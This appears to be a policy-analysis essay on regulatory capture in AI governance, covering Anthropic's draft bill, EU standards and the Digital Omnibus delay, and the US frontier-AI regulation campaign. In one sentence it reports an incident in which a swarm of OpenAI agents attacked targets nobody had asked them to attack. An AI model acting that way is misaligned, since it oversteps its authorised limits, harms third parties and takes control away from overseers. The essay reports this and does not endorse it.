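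The draft can also be compared with what Anthropic said in public. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company's published framework called for federal law to override state law only in a "surgical" way. Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on this was "not precise enough". The difference may come from careless drafting, or Anthropic may have asked for more in private than in public. Amodei hadn't read the text, which fits the first explanation but doesn't settle the matter, because the staff who wrote it were also acting for the company.

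Hall and Deardorff's theory would predict the offices' request for text if those offices already wanted a law along these lines. If they had instead leaned toward the FRONTIER Act and switched after reading Anthropic's draft, persuasion would be the better explanation. To tell the difference, an investigator would need to know which offices asked for the text and what they had supported earlier.

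The draft has not become law, so it has not yet caused the policy shift that the three-part test requires. Researchers can watch for one by comparing later federal bills with the leaked text. Matching $1 billion and 50-person thresholds would be poor evidence of copying, because Cimino said Anthropic took them directly from California law, and any other drafter could have done the same. The one-sided list of harms for the court to consider is more distinctive, so if a later bill repeated it in nearly the same words, Anthropic's draft would be the likely source.

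Amodei had drafted legislation before. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on his December post, quotes him describing his work on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill from 2024. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, wrote most of a letter proposing amendments, and called the governor. Legislators adopted several of Anthropic's proposals, but the governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic had access and influenced the text, but because the bill never became law, nobody can assess its effect on the public.

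### The EU's code of practice

A government can also change its priorities by removing words, which is much harder to trace. Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, took comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final code came out in July 2025.

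The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models would have to address. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks to consider. The final code names four risks that every such developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they identify. The British institute's priorities shifted in much the same way in the same months.

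Text matching can show exactly when the drafters removed discrimination from the main list, but not who wanted it removed, because a deletion leaves no new words to compare with a lobbyist's paper. A researcher would have to check the participants' requests to see who had asked for the change before March 2025. The drafters could also have had an innocent reason. The AI Act defines systemic risks as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and they could reasonably have concluded that discrimination doesn't fit this definition, since simple models discriminate too.

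Access to the drafters was unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group with similar aims, reported in April 2025 that model developers could attend separate workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups, while most civil society groups had to rely on large online meetings and written comments. No one disputes that the workshops took place.

The AI Act partly explains the workshops. It allows the EU's AI Office to invite developers to help draw up the code, and describes civil society, academics and other companies as supporting the process. Some special access for developers was therefore consistent with the Act, and anyone who thinks developers should not help to write their own rules is objecting to a decision made by legislators. The workshops are still useful evidence that developers had an opportunity to influence the code. The case that they did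 influence it would be fairly strong if the records showed that developers asked there for discrimination to come off the main list, and that the drafters had planned to keep it until then.

### Who writes European AI standards

The AI Act states many duties in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust, and technical standards supply the detail. A company that follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, so whoever writes the standards has a good deal of influence over what the law requires in practice.

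The European Commission gave this work to two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, which run a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to the committee and vote on the results. In early 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory examined the committee's roughly 140 members and found that more than half worked for companies or consultancies, including large American technology firms, while fewer than a tenth represented civil society.

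A corporate majority on a standards committee is only moderate evidence of capture, because an uncaptured committee would probably have one too. Standards committees draw on the same small, mostly corporate pool of experts as AI testing institutes. Meetings can also continue for years, and a company can pay an engineer to attend them, whereas a small charity may have nobody to spare. A more worrying possibility is that companies dominate the drafting even more than the membership, because the people with time to attend also have time to write.

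Outsiders can't easily check this because the committee doesn't publish its working drafts, but the relevant records exist. When a draft goes out for comment, standards bodies enter each objection in a table with the clause it concerns, the proposed replacement wording and the committee's decision. A researcher with those tables could follow a sentence from proposal to final standard without matching software. The tables normally list a comment under a country's standards body, though, so a change listed as German or Irish might have come from a ministry, a university or the local office of an American developer. To find out which, the researcher would also need the national body's own papers.

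## Influence through information and shared outlook

Officials sometimes side with an industry because it supplied most of what they read, or because they have come to see the subject as the industry's staff do. An industry can gain influence in these ways without offering anyone a job or drafting any of the law, so investigators have much less evidence to find. The papers of a standards committee, for example, might show who proposed a sentence but not why the other members found it reasonable.

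### How information can exhaust a regulator

Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, used the term "information capture" for the way a group can gain control of a regulation by supplying far more information than it needs to make its point. American agencies must consider every comment, however long or technical, whereas appeal courts restrict the length of a lawyer's brief and even the size of the type. A company that files 1,000 pages with an agency leaves almost all the work of reading them to others.

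Part of that burden falls on rival groups. Suppose a charity has 200 hours to spend on a pollution rule, and checking one technical filing takes ten hours. If companies submit ten filings, the charity can check them all and still have 100 hours to write its own comment, but if they submit 40, checking them all would take 400 hours. Its donors may also lose interest once the argument moves from cancer to valve testing. Wagner expects such groups to drop out as participation takes more resources and produces fewer results they can show donors.

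The agency then loses the people who would have told it which of the industry's points were trivial or wrong. Its record is one-sided and the threats of lawsuits come mainly from the industry, so its staff may give way on some points to get the rule finished. Wagner argues that this can happen even if officials are determined to resist and the companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone.

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for this imbalance in 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution. Before publishing a proposal, the agency logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry and 0.7 with public interest groups. Industry later sent 81% of the formal comments, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. The paper also quotes an earlier interview in which a company official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation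 with supporting data, which the company gave the EPA before the agency had really begun its own work.

Of the significant changes the EPA made after the comment period, 83% weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one. These figures are rough, because the researchers assumed that every weakening change came from industry, and their coders often disagreed about how to classify the changes.

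The study shows a very large imbalance in access, but it doesn't show that complexity caused it. Public interest groups may have cared more about other rules, and the EPA needed data that only the factories had. A better test would compare complicated rules with simpler ones that matter as much to public health. If Wagner is right, public interest groups should be more likely to abandon the complicated ones.

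### How officials come to share an industry's outlook

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three ways officials can absorb an industry's assumptions. They are more likely to accept a position from people they regard as part of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they see regularly (relationships).

He supports each with experiments. Swiss officers in training who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. People offered more money to players who had been labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Supermarket cashiers worked faster when productive colleagues sat behind them and could see them, but only if they often shared shifts with those colleagues.

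Kwak then applies these ideas to American bank regulators before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Few people became bank regulators to protect consumers, because no agency had that as its main job until 2010. That year, staff setting up a new consumer agency visited a large bank, where an executive mistook another regulator's employee for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the employee told him. Bankers also had status because of their wealth and because famous economists endorsed their mathematical models of risk. Officials who couldn't follow the mathematics had to choose between those models and older rules that everyone knew were crude.

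The regulators' decisions often matched what banks wanted. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, Citibank's main regulator, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to the fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. In 2003 the same agency proposed to override more state laws and received over 2,700 letters. The vast majority of those that weren't form letters opposed the plan, but the agency kept its main provisions.

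The agency heard plenty from opponents, so information capture explains the 2003 decision poorly. A shared outlook explains it better, but so does a sincere belief that a single national rule would make credit cheaper. Kwak concedes that such arguments were plausible at the time. In a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) wrote that the hard part had been telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In the chapter, he accepts that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome.

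The experiments show that identity and status can affect behaviour, but mostly in artificial games with small stakes. The study of Australian nursing home inspectors found that inspectors' sympathies explained little of how toughly they enforced the standards. A regulator could test Kwak's theory by assigning examiners to banks at random and moving some after one year and others after five. If those who stayed longer became more lenient, ideology would be an unlikely explanation, because random assignment would have spread people of every ideology across both groups. But they might have become more lenient because they had learned which of a bank's faults were harmless.

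### Whether firms must have intended it

Carpenter and Moss think cultural capture is increasingly relevant, but they count a changed climate of opinion as capture only if firms deliberately caused it for their own benefit and it harmed the public. Suppose AI developers pay for seminars that persuade officials safety tests are pointless, the officials drop a useful test, and accidents follow. This could qualify as capture if the developers' internal papers show that they meant the seminars to have this effect on officials' views, but not if the officials had picked up the same belief from engineers they admired, even with the same results.

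One objection to this definition is that it excludes the most effective influence. If regulators already share an industry's outlook, the industry has no need to lobby them, so an investigator will find no action, let alone intent. The definition can also miss information capture, which Wagner thinks can occur without anyone wanting it. The problem is serious for AI because agenda-setting, the channel experts named most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews, works largely by changing what officials worry about.

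Without the condition, though, an official whom industry had persuaded with a correct argument would look captured, and nobody accused of sharing an industry's outlook could disprove the charge. It seems better to keep the strict definition and accept that capture is only one way industry can have too much influence. Many remedies don't depend on intent anyway. Wagner suggests, for example, appointing advocates for groups that are missing from a rulemaking, and having courts defer more to an agency when all sides have taken part vigorously.

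### Evidence in public comments on AI

In November 2026 Tran and colleagues tested whether public comments give companies an information advantage in American AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments on 40 proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with near-duplicates and files without usable text, which left 2,664.

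They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract the sources that each comment cited, and checked its results against 101 comments that they had marked by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations that were there, depending on the kind of text. It was worse at identifying authors' employers, missing about 35%. A separate program classified organisations by industry and got 84 out of 100 test cases right.

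These errors probably don't explain the main results. If the model had missed a fifth of the citations in business comments and none in anyone else's, groups that cited equally often would have appeared to differ by only 25%. The reported differences were much larger.

| Commenter | All citations, compared with a business comment of the same length | Research articles, compared in the same way | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own |
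|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1 | 1 | 15.6% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.1 times (could be chance) | 1.6% |
| Government | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | 15.6% |
| Civil society | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 13.7% |
| University | 2.4 times | 8.2 times | 40.3% |
| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.6 times | Not reported |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent them, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. The researchers suggest that companies may leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, a company's own comment contains only part of the evidence its side supplied.

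About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet been through peer review, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. Computer scientists routinely publish preprints, so citing one is not a reliable sign that a commenter's evidence is weak.

Over half of the 779 organisations in the self-citation analysis cited their own material at least once, counting websites as well as research. Of these, 38 accounted for 55% of all self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Universities cited their own research most often, according to Tran and colleagues' figures, although they write at one point that businesses did. Businesses stood out for citing preprints, which made up 64% of their citations to their own research, compared with 39% for universities.

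Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone can lead to information capture. They add that companies' failure to cite evidence is hard to reconcile with their calls for evidence-based policy.

The study is good evidence that companies don't dominate the research cited in these comments. It is weaker evidence against information capture in Wagner's sense, which is about volume. The researchers compared comments of equal length and removed attached reports, so a company that overwhelmed an agency with documents would not stand out. Businesses also sent more comments than any other group (709). Wagner worries about masses of technical detail that outsiders can't check at all, whereas a citation can make a claim easier to check. A company could supply plenty of such detail from its own records without citing anything.

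A smaller uncertainty is whether all 40 proposals and requests contributed comments long enough to count, since one of the statistical models includes all 2,664 comments but lists only 26 proposals and requests.

The study also covers what commenters supplied, not what officials read or used, and it can't include private meetings. If Wagner and colleagues had looked only at comments on the EPA's rules, they would have missed the 84 informal contacts per rule that took place before those comments. AI companies could also send comments with little detail because they have already explained their position in person.

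### Safety claims, research money and access to models

Companies can also influence which evidence exists. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use technical claims about safety to redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that suit them. If a developer designs a test, publishes its models' scores and persuades officials to treat a good score as proof of safety, the developer has largely set the standard it must meet. Similarly, they argue that a company that trains a model on artificial data may claim that data protection law no longer applies to it.

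Their paper explains how such claims can work against regulation, but not how often they have changed a rule. A claim that suits the developer can also be true, since the developer's test may be the best one available. Promoting that test while opposing any check by outsiders would be more suspicious.

Many university researchers depend on industry, so universities may not provide independent evidence. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla traced the funding of computer scientists at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could establish had received money from these companies. Companies also control much of the computing power and data that AI research needs, so they can affect which questions academics can study, even without asking for particular answers.

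Funding alone doesn't show bias. Companies may choose academics who already agree with them, and some funded researchers criticise their funders. A researcher could compare what funded and unfunded academics conclude about the same question, and check whether the funded academics' views changed after they received the money. This would still miss questions that nobody studied because no company would fund them. Tran and colleagues identified self-citation by an author's employer, so if a developer cites a university paper that it paid for, their results count the paper as someone else's evidence.

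Government evaluators depend on companies more directly. The agreements that gave the American institute access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024 were voluntary. In April that year, Politico reported that most leading developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to such testing at a summit five months earlier. Both institutes have since tested several models before release. But when access is voluntary, a developer can decide which version evaluators see, how long they have and whether they can switch off its safeguards. This gives an institute a reason to soften its criticism of one model if it expects to need access to the next.

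The problem here is too little information. Wagner mostly describes the problem of too much, although she notes that secrecy also makes it harder to take part. The law can reduce regulators' dependence on developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can fine a developer that refuses, but it may still need the developer's help to understand what it finds.

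Voluntary access doesn't prove that evaluators hold back. Comparing their reports on closed models with their reports on models that anyone can download might reveal restraint, since developers can't withdraw access to the downloadable ones. Harsher or faster reports on downloadable models would be consistent with restraint on closed ones, but they could also have other causes, because downloadable models often have weaker safeguards and many of the best are Chinese. The American centre published a critical evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025, after the AI Action Plan had directed it to examine Chinese models, so politics could explain the critical tone as easily as secure access to the models could.

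### What outsiders could measure

A researcher could use Tran and colleagues' data to test influence more directly, by checking which of the commenters' sources the agencies cited in the documents they issued in response. The test would need to account for which sources were relevant. Suppose commenters supplied 1,000 sources, 200 of them by company authors, and the agencies cited 20 of the company sources (10%) and 30 of the other 800 (about 4%). That gap could arise even if officials had no preference for company evidence. If the documents addressed a technical question to which all the company sources but only 300 of the others were relevant, the agencies cited 10% of the relevant sources in each group.

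This measure could also understate influence. Officials may take an idea from a private briefing but cite an academic paper for it, or cite university research without knowing that a developer funded it. The measure could overstate influence too, because agencies often cite comments they later reject.

Officials who start to use a term that first appeared in company papers may also have adopted the companies' way of dividing up the subject. In July 2023 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies published a paper on regulating "frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. The same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

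The order of events fits company influence, but the July paper had many authors from outside industry, and the government needed some name for the most advanced systems. Companies can also publish faster than academics, so a term may appear first in company papers even if it began in a university seminar. And officials who adopt a term don't necessarily adopt the policy that came with it. A government could, for example, use "frontier AI" to decide which developers to regulate most strictly. A researcher would learn more from terms that carry a judgment, such as "burdensome" for a safety test, and from whether officials started using them before or after they met the companies.

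Participation over the life of a rule is easier to count. A researcher could list the groups that contacted an agency before the draft, during the comment period and after the final rule, and see which groups dropped out. If ten charities and ten companies took part at first, and one charity and nine companies remained at the end, that would fit Wagner's theory. But the charities might have left because the draft satisfied them, so the researcher would have to ask them why.

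## Two disputed cases tested against all the signs

Two recent disputes have produced enough evidence to test every sign, and they involve opposite kinds of alleged capture. In the European Union, critics say technology companies got the AI Act's main duties postponed, which would be corrosive capture. In the United States, critics say the leading developers want strict federal rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them, which would be entry-barrier capture.

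### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, on 19 November 2025. One proposal covered the AI Act, and another covered data protection, cookies and related rules. The European Parliament and the member governments agreed on the AI text on 7 May 2026, and it came into force on 27 July.

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if people use it for certain sensitive purposes, such as hiring or policing, or if it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device. Companies must test and document these systems and make sure humans can oversee them. The amendment delayed the start of these duties by 16 months for sensitive uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for products, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

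The Commission's main reason was that companies could not yet comply properly. CEN and CENELEC had missed their 2025 deadline for the technical standards, several governments had not named the authorities that would enforce the duties, and the Commission's own guidance was late. It also wanted to cut costs for European companies. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had urged this in a 2024 report on competitiveness, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules.

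The Commission first proposed delaying the duties for sensitive uses until six months after it confirmed that the standards and other help were ready, or until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lawmakers dropped that condition and kept only the final date.

### Who asked for the delay, and when

On 3 July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, published a letter asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years, for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause. Less than five months later, the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems.

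This looks like a government giving way to pressure, though the idea of a postponement came before the letter. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had said in early June that she would not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards weren't ready. Companies, however, had been complaining about the Act long before June. France and Germany also called for a 12-month delay at a summit in Berlin the day before the Commission published its proposal.

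The Commission's original formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the delay the late standards can explain. If the standards had been ready at the end of 2026, duties for sensitive uses would have started at the end of June 2027, about 11 months later than planned. Late standards would then account for about 11 of the 16 months of delay. If the standards had slipped by another half-year, they would account for all of it. Lawmakers also had a legitimate reason to prefer a fixed date, since companies and regulators can plan for one.

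This estimate assumes that industry didn't cause the delay in the standards, which may be wrong. Most members of the committee writing them worked for companies or consultancies. If some of those members slowed the work to force a postponement, the Commission's best excuse would itself be a result of capture. Nobody has published evidence that they did, and standards on an unfamiliar technology could easily run late without deliberate delay. But outsiders can't check, because they can't see the committee's working drafts. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open.

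### Matching the text against lobbying papers

The most detailed case against the package is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), which compares the Commission's wording with what companies had asked for. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight major changes in that comparison closely matched the positions of large technology companies and their lobby groups.

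At least five of the changes concern data protection and cookies, which the Commission dealt with in the other proposal. These changes may show how the Commission treated industry's requests in general, but they are not evidence about the postponement.

Some matches are also closer than others. In a paper dated 16 August 2025, Google asked the German government to let companies charge for or refuse people's requests to see their own data when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission later proposed amending the same article of the data protection law to let companies refuse when somebody abuses this right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both versions would help a company that wanted to turn people away, but they set different conditions, and the two additions share no run of five words.

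DigitalEurope, a trade association, came closer to getting what it wanted. It asked the EU to clarify that data with the names replaced by codes is not personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission proposed almost exactly that. But the EU's highest court had ruled in September 2025 that such data is not always personal for everyone who receives it, and the Commission said its text wrote that ruling into law. Privacy groups replied that the text went further than the court had. A researcher trying to separate the lobby's influence from the court's would have to find out who requested the part of the text that goes beyond the ruling.

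Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concede that insurers, rather than technology companies, seem to have been decisive in loosening the rules on automated decisions. This makes their comparison more credible. But they chose which changes to examine and didn't count the requests that the Commission turned down, so seven out of eight is not the share of requests it adopted.

### Meetings, advisers and the Ombudsman

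Since January 2025 the Commission's managers have had to disclose their meetings with lobbyists. These disclosures leave out the junior officials who do much of the drafting, and they don't cover what companies told national governments. Google's paper is public only because German law requires lobbyists to publish such papers. Germany then pressed for changes in Brussels, so anyone who checked only the Commission's own meetings would have missed this route through the German government.

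The evidence on revolving doors is thin. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns a complaint from four civil society organisations about an alleged conflict of interest in the appointment of a special envoy for industrial AI. The complaint doesn't by itself show that there was a conflict. The appointment could help explain the postponement only if the envoy was already advising the Commission while it prepared or negotiated the amendment.

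In November 2025 Anjinho found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals on sustainability reporting, farming and migrant smuggling. She discussed the subject again before the European Parliament's legal affairs committee in September 2026 (Anjinho, 2026, *Ombudsman findings regarding urgent decision making and better regulation*). Her 2025 findings suggest that the Commission tended to neglect proper procedure when in a hurry. They do not cover the Digital Omnibus, and an agency can neglect procedure without any company asking it to.

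Critics make a similar complaint about the AI amendment. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* describes weak evidence, no proper impact assessment and too little consultation of public-interest groups. The Commission published a staff paper with its proposal, but not the full assessment that normally accompanies a major law. This matters for the test of capture because a full assessment would have been the obvious place to look for an official estimate of what the public would lose from the delay.

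A shared outlook is even harder to establish. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch group that studies multinational companies, argues that the largest technology firms framed Europe's choice as one between loosening its rules and falling behind. The Commission's language about competitiveness fits that account, but it fits Draghi's report equally well, and officials had plenty of reasons to worry about European growth regardless of what the firms told them.

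### Where industry lost

Industry did not get everything it asked for. The companies that signed the July letter also wanted a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models, but those duties began on schedule in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and by 1 September 2026 it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). This is fairly good evidence that developers did not control the whole Act, because these duties fall directly on the companies that build the most capable models.

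Lawmakers also rejected part of the Commission's proposal. A company can decide that its system is not high-risk even though people use it for a listed purpose, but it must then enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to delete this duty, but the final law kept part of it. AlgorithmWatch, which opposed the amendment overall, welcomed that. Registration costs little, and without it outsiders could not easily find out which companies had exempted themselves.

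The amendment's most publicised restriction is a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce fake naked images of real people. Lawmakers added it to the Commission's proposal after users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. It should hardly change anyone's verdict on capture, because few developers earn much from such images or would defend them in public, so even a parliament captured by industry could have passed it.

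The biggest disputed request was the delay itself, and the companies got it. In Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint statement, nine organisations asked the Parliament and the governments to reject the deal altogether, arguing that it emboldened industry lobbying, but they failed. But elected politicians approved the postponement in a vote, so it resembles repeal by a legislature more than quiet neglect by an agency. Carpenter and Moss think repeal is less likely to be capture.

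### The campaign for frontier AI law

While European lawmakers were finishing the amendment, American developers were starting to ask for more regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for a way to slow AI down if necessary.

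The heads of the companies joined in on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI's growing ability to build better AI could outrun people's ability to control it. He also described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed a three-step plan:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
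- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk agreed within about an hour, OpenAI's Sam Altman by 12.30 and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis by seven that evening.

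On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to testing by the government or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and further rules would moderate the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that the government could block a model's release and its use inside the company. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation",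 according to VandeHei and Allen.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who ran White House AI policy until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, has made the charge most often. In November he argued that Amodei's rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

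The argument about fixed costs is sound if the law covers small companies. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend 50%. However, Amodei's principles are for frontier developers.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October supports Sacks's argument more than the essays do. It would treat a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If chips rent for $2 an hour and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, such a run takes about seven million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A well-funded start-up can already afford this, and more start-ups will as computing gets cheaper. Sacks conceded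 that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if lawmakers limited them to true frontier companies.

Lawmakers could do that fairly easily. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would have had little reason to support it. If a federal bill had no exemption for smaller developers and Anthropic resisted adding one, that would be much better evidence that it was trying to create a barrier than anything in Amodei's essays.

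*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes two other objections that Sacks raised in September. He said that companies wanted to suspend competition law "so you can form a cartel", and to replace product liability with an approval process. Amodei had in fact asked for government mediation or "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In July, two months before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had introduced a bill to exempt AI companies from competition law when they share information about security threats. The essay therefore can't have caused the bill, though companies may have asked for something similar in private.

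Smaller developers object as well. Mills quotes Aidan Gomez, head of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, as saying the plan looked like a disguised anti-competitive scheme that would let "market-dominant" companies define the safety standards. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are reportedly planning a standards body, and critics fear it will shut out developers of open models. Open-model developers have a particular reason to worry about government power to block releases, because they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Safety advocates use the same fact to argue that open models need rules too.

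### How the companies have replied

Amodei acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. His November essay answers some of the specific charges. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. He also said that companies can't simply slow down by themselves because a single defector would be enough to put the public at risk.

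These are real concessions, because protection from state laws and lawsuits would be worth a lot to a large developer. They also differ from some of the companies' earlier proposals. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden several kinds of state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June framework set out the overriding of state laws far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors needed to make the rules work. Amodei supports liability only for companies that fail to take reasonable care, whereas the EU's new liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, hold makers of defective software responsible even if they were careful.

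The companies have also accepted some of the limits they recommend for others. In September Sacks dared them to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic has since brought in embedded evaluators, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and introduced a 14-day wait before new models can help with research to make models more capable. By Sacks's test, these steps should count somewhat in its favour, yet he repeated the charge in November. They shouldn't count for much, because a market leader can withstand a short delay more easily than its rivals can.

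A desire to avoid harsher rules would also explain the campaign. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown designed by others, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to outlaw the most advanced AI. If that was the motive, the companies want weaker rules than they would otherwise face, which is closer to corrosive capture than to building a barrier. Amodei's plan is stricter than having no federal law but more lenient than a ban, so the direction of the alleged capture depends on what Congress would have done without the campaign.

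### Whether any proposal has become law

None of the campaign's federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. VandeHei and Allen wrote that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House. According to Amodei, it encourages the whole industry to admit embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it can't keep a start-up out of the market.

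One of the bills before Congress is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI discusses. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated it over several months. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, had motivated her to support the bill. Anyone who later traced the bill's causes would have to decide whether to count that announcement as lobbying or as news. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but one academic told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed.

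Without a policy shift, the second part of Carpenter and Moss's test is unmet. Sacks is therefore alleging an attempt at capture, or predicting what the rules would do, rather than describing capture that has happened. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the term for a different reason. He argues that large companies originated the proposed rules, so they have no need to capture them. Posner might agree, but Carpenter and Moss's definition also covers captured legislatures.

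So far, American officials have mostly resisted. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the September essay by saying that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that the industry's leaders were becoming a political liability in Washington. This is decent evidence that officials had not adopted Amodei's outlook. It doesn't show that they were independent of industry in general, because Congress did nothing, which is also what investors and companies that oppose regulation wanted.

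### Accusers with interests of their own

Many of the people alleging capture stand to gain or lose from the rules. Gomez runs a competitor that might have to pay for compliance. Sacks built the administration's hands-off policy and reportedly had stakes in many AI-linked companies. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, said that Anthropic and OpenAI risked creating "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale invests in Anthropic, which might profit from such an oligopoly, so his warning went against that interest. But he also invests in other technology companies, which might prefer to avoid the rules.

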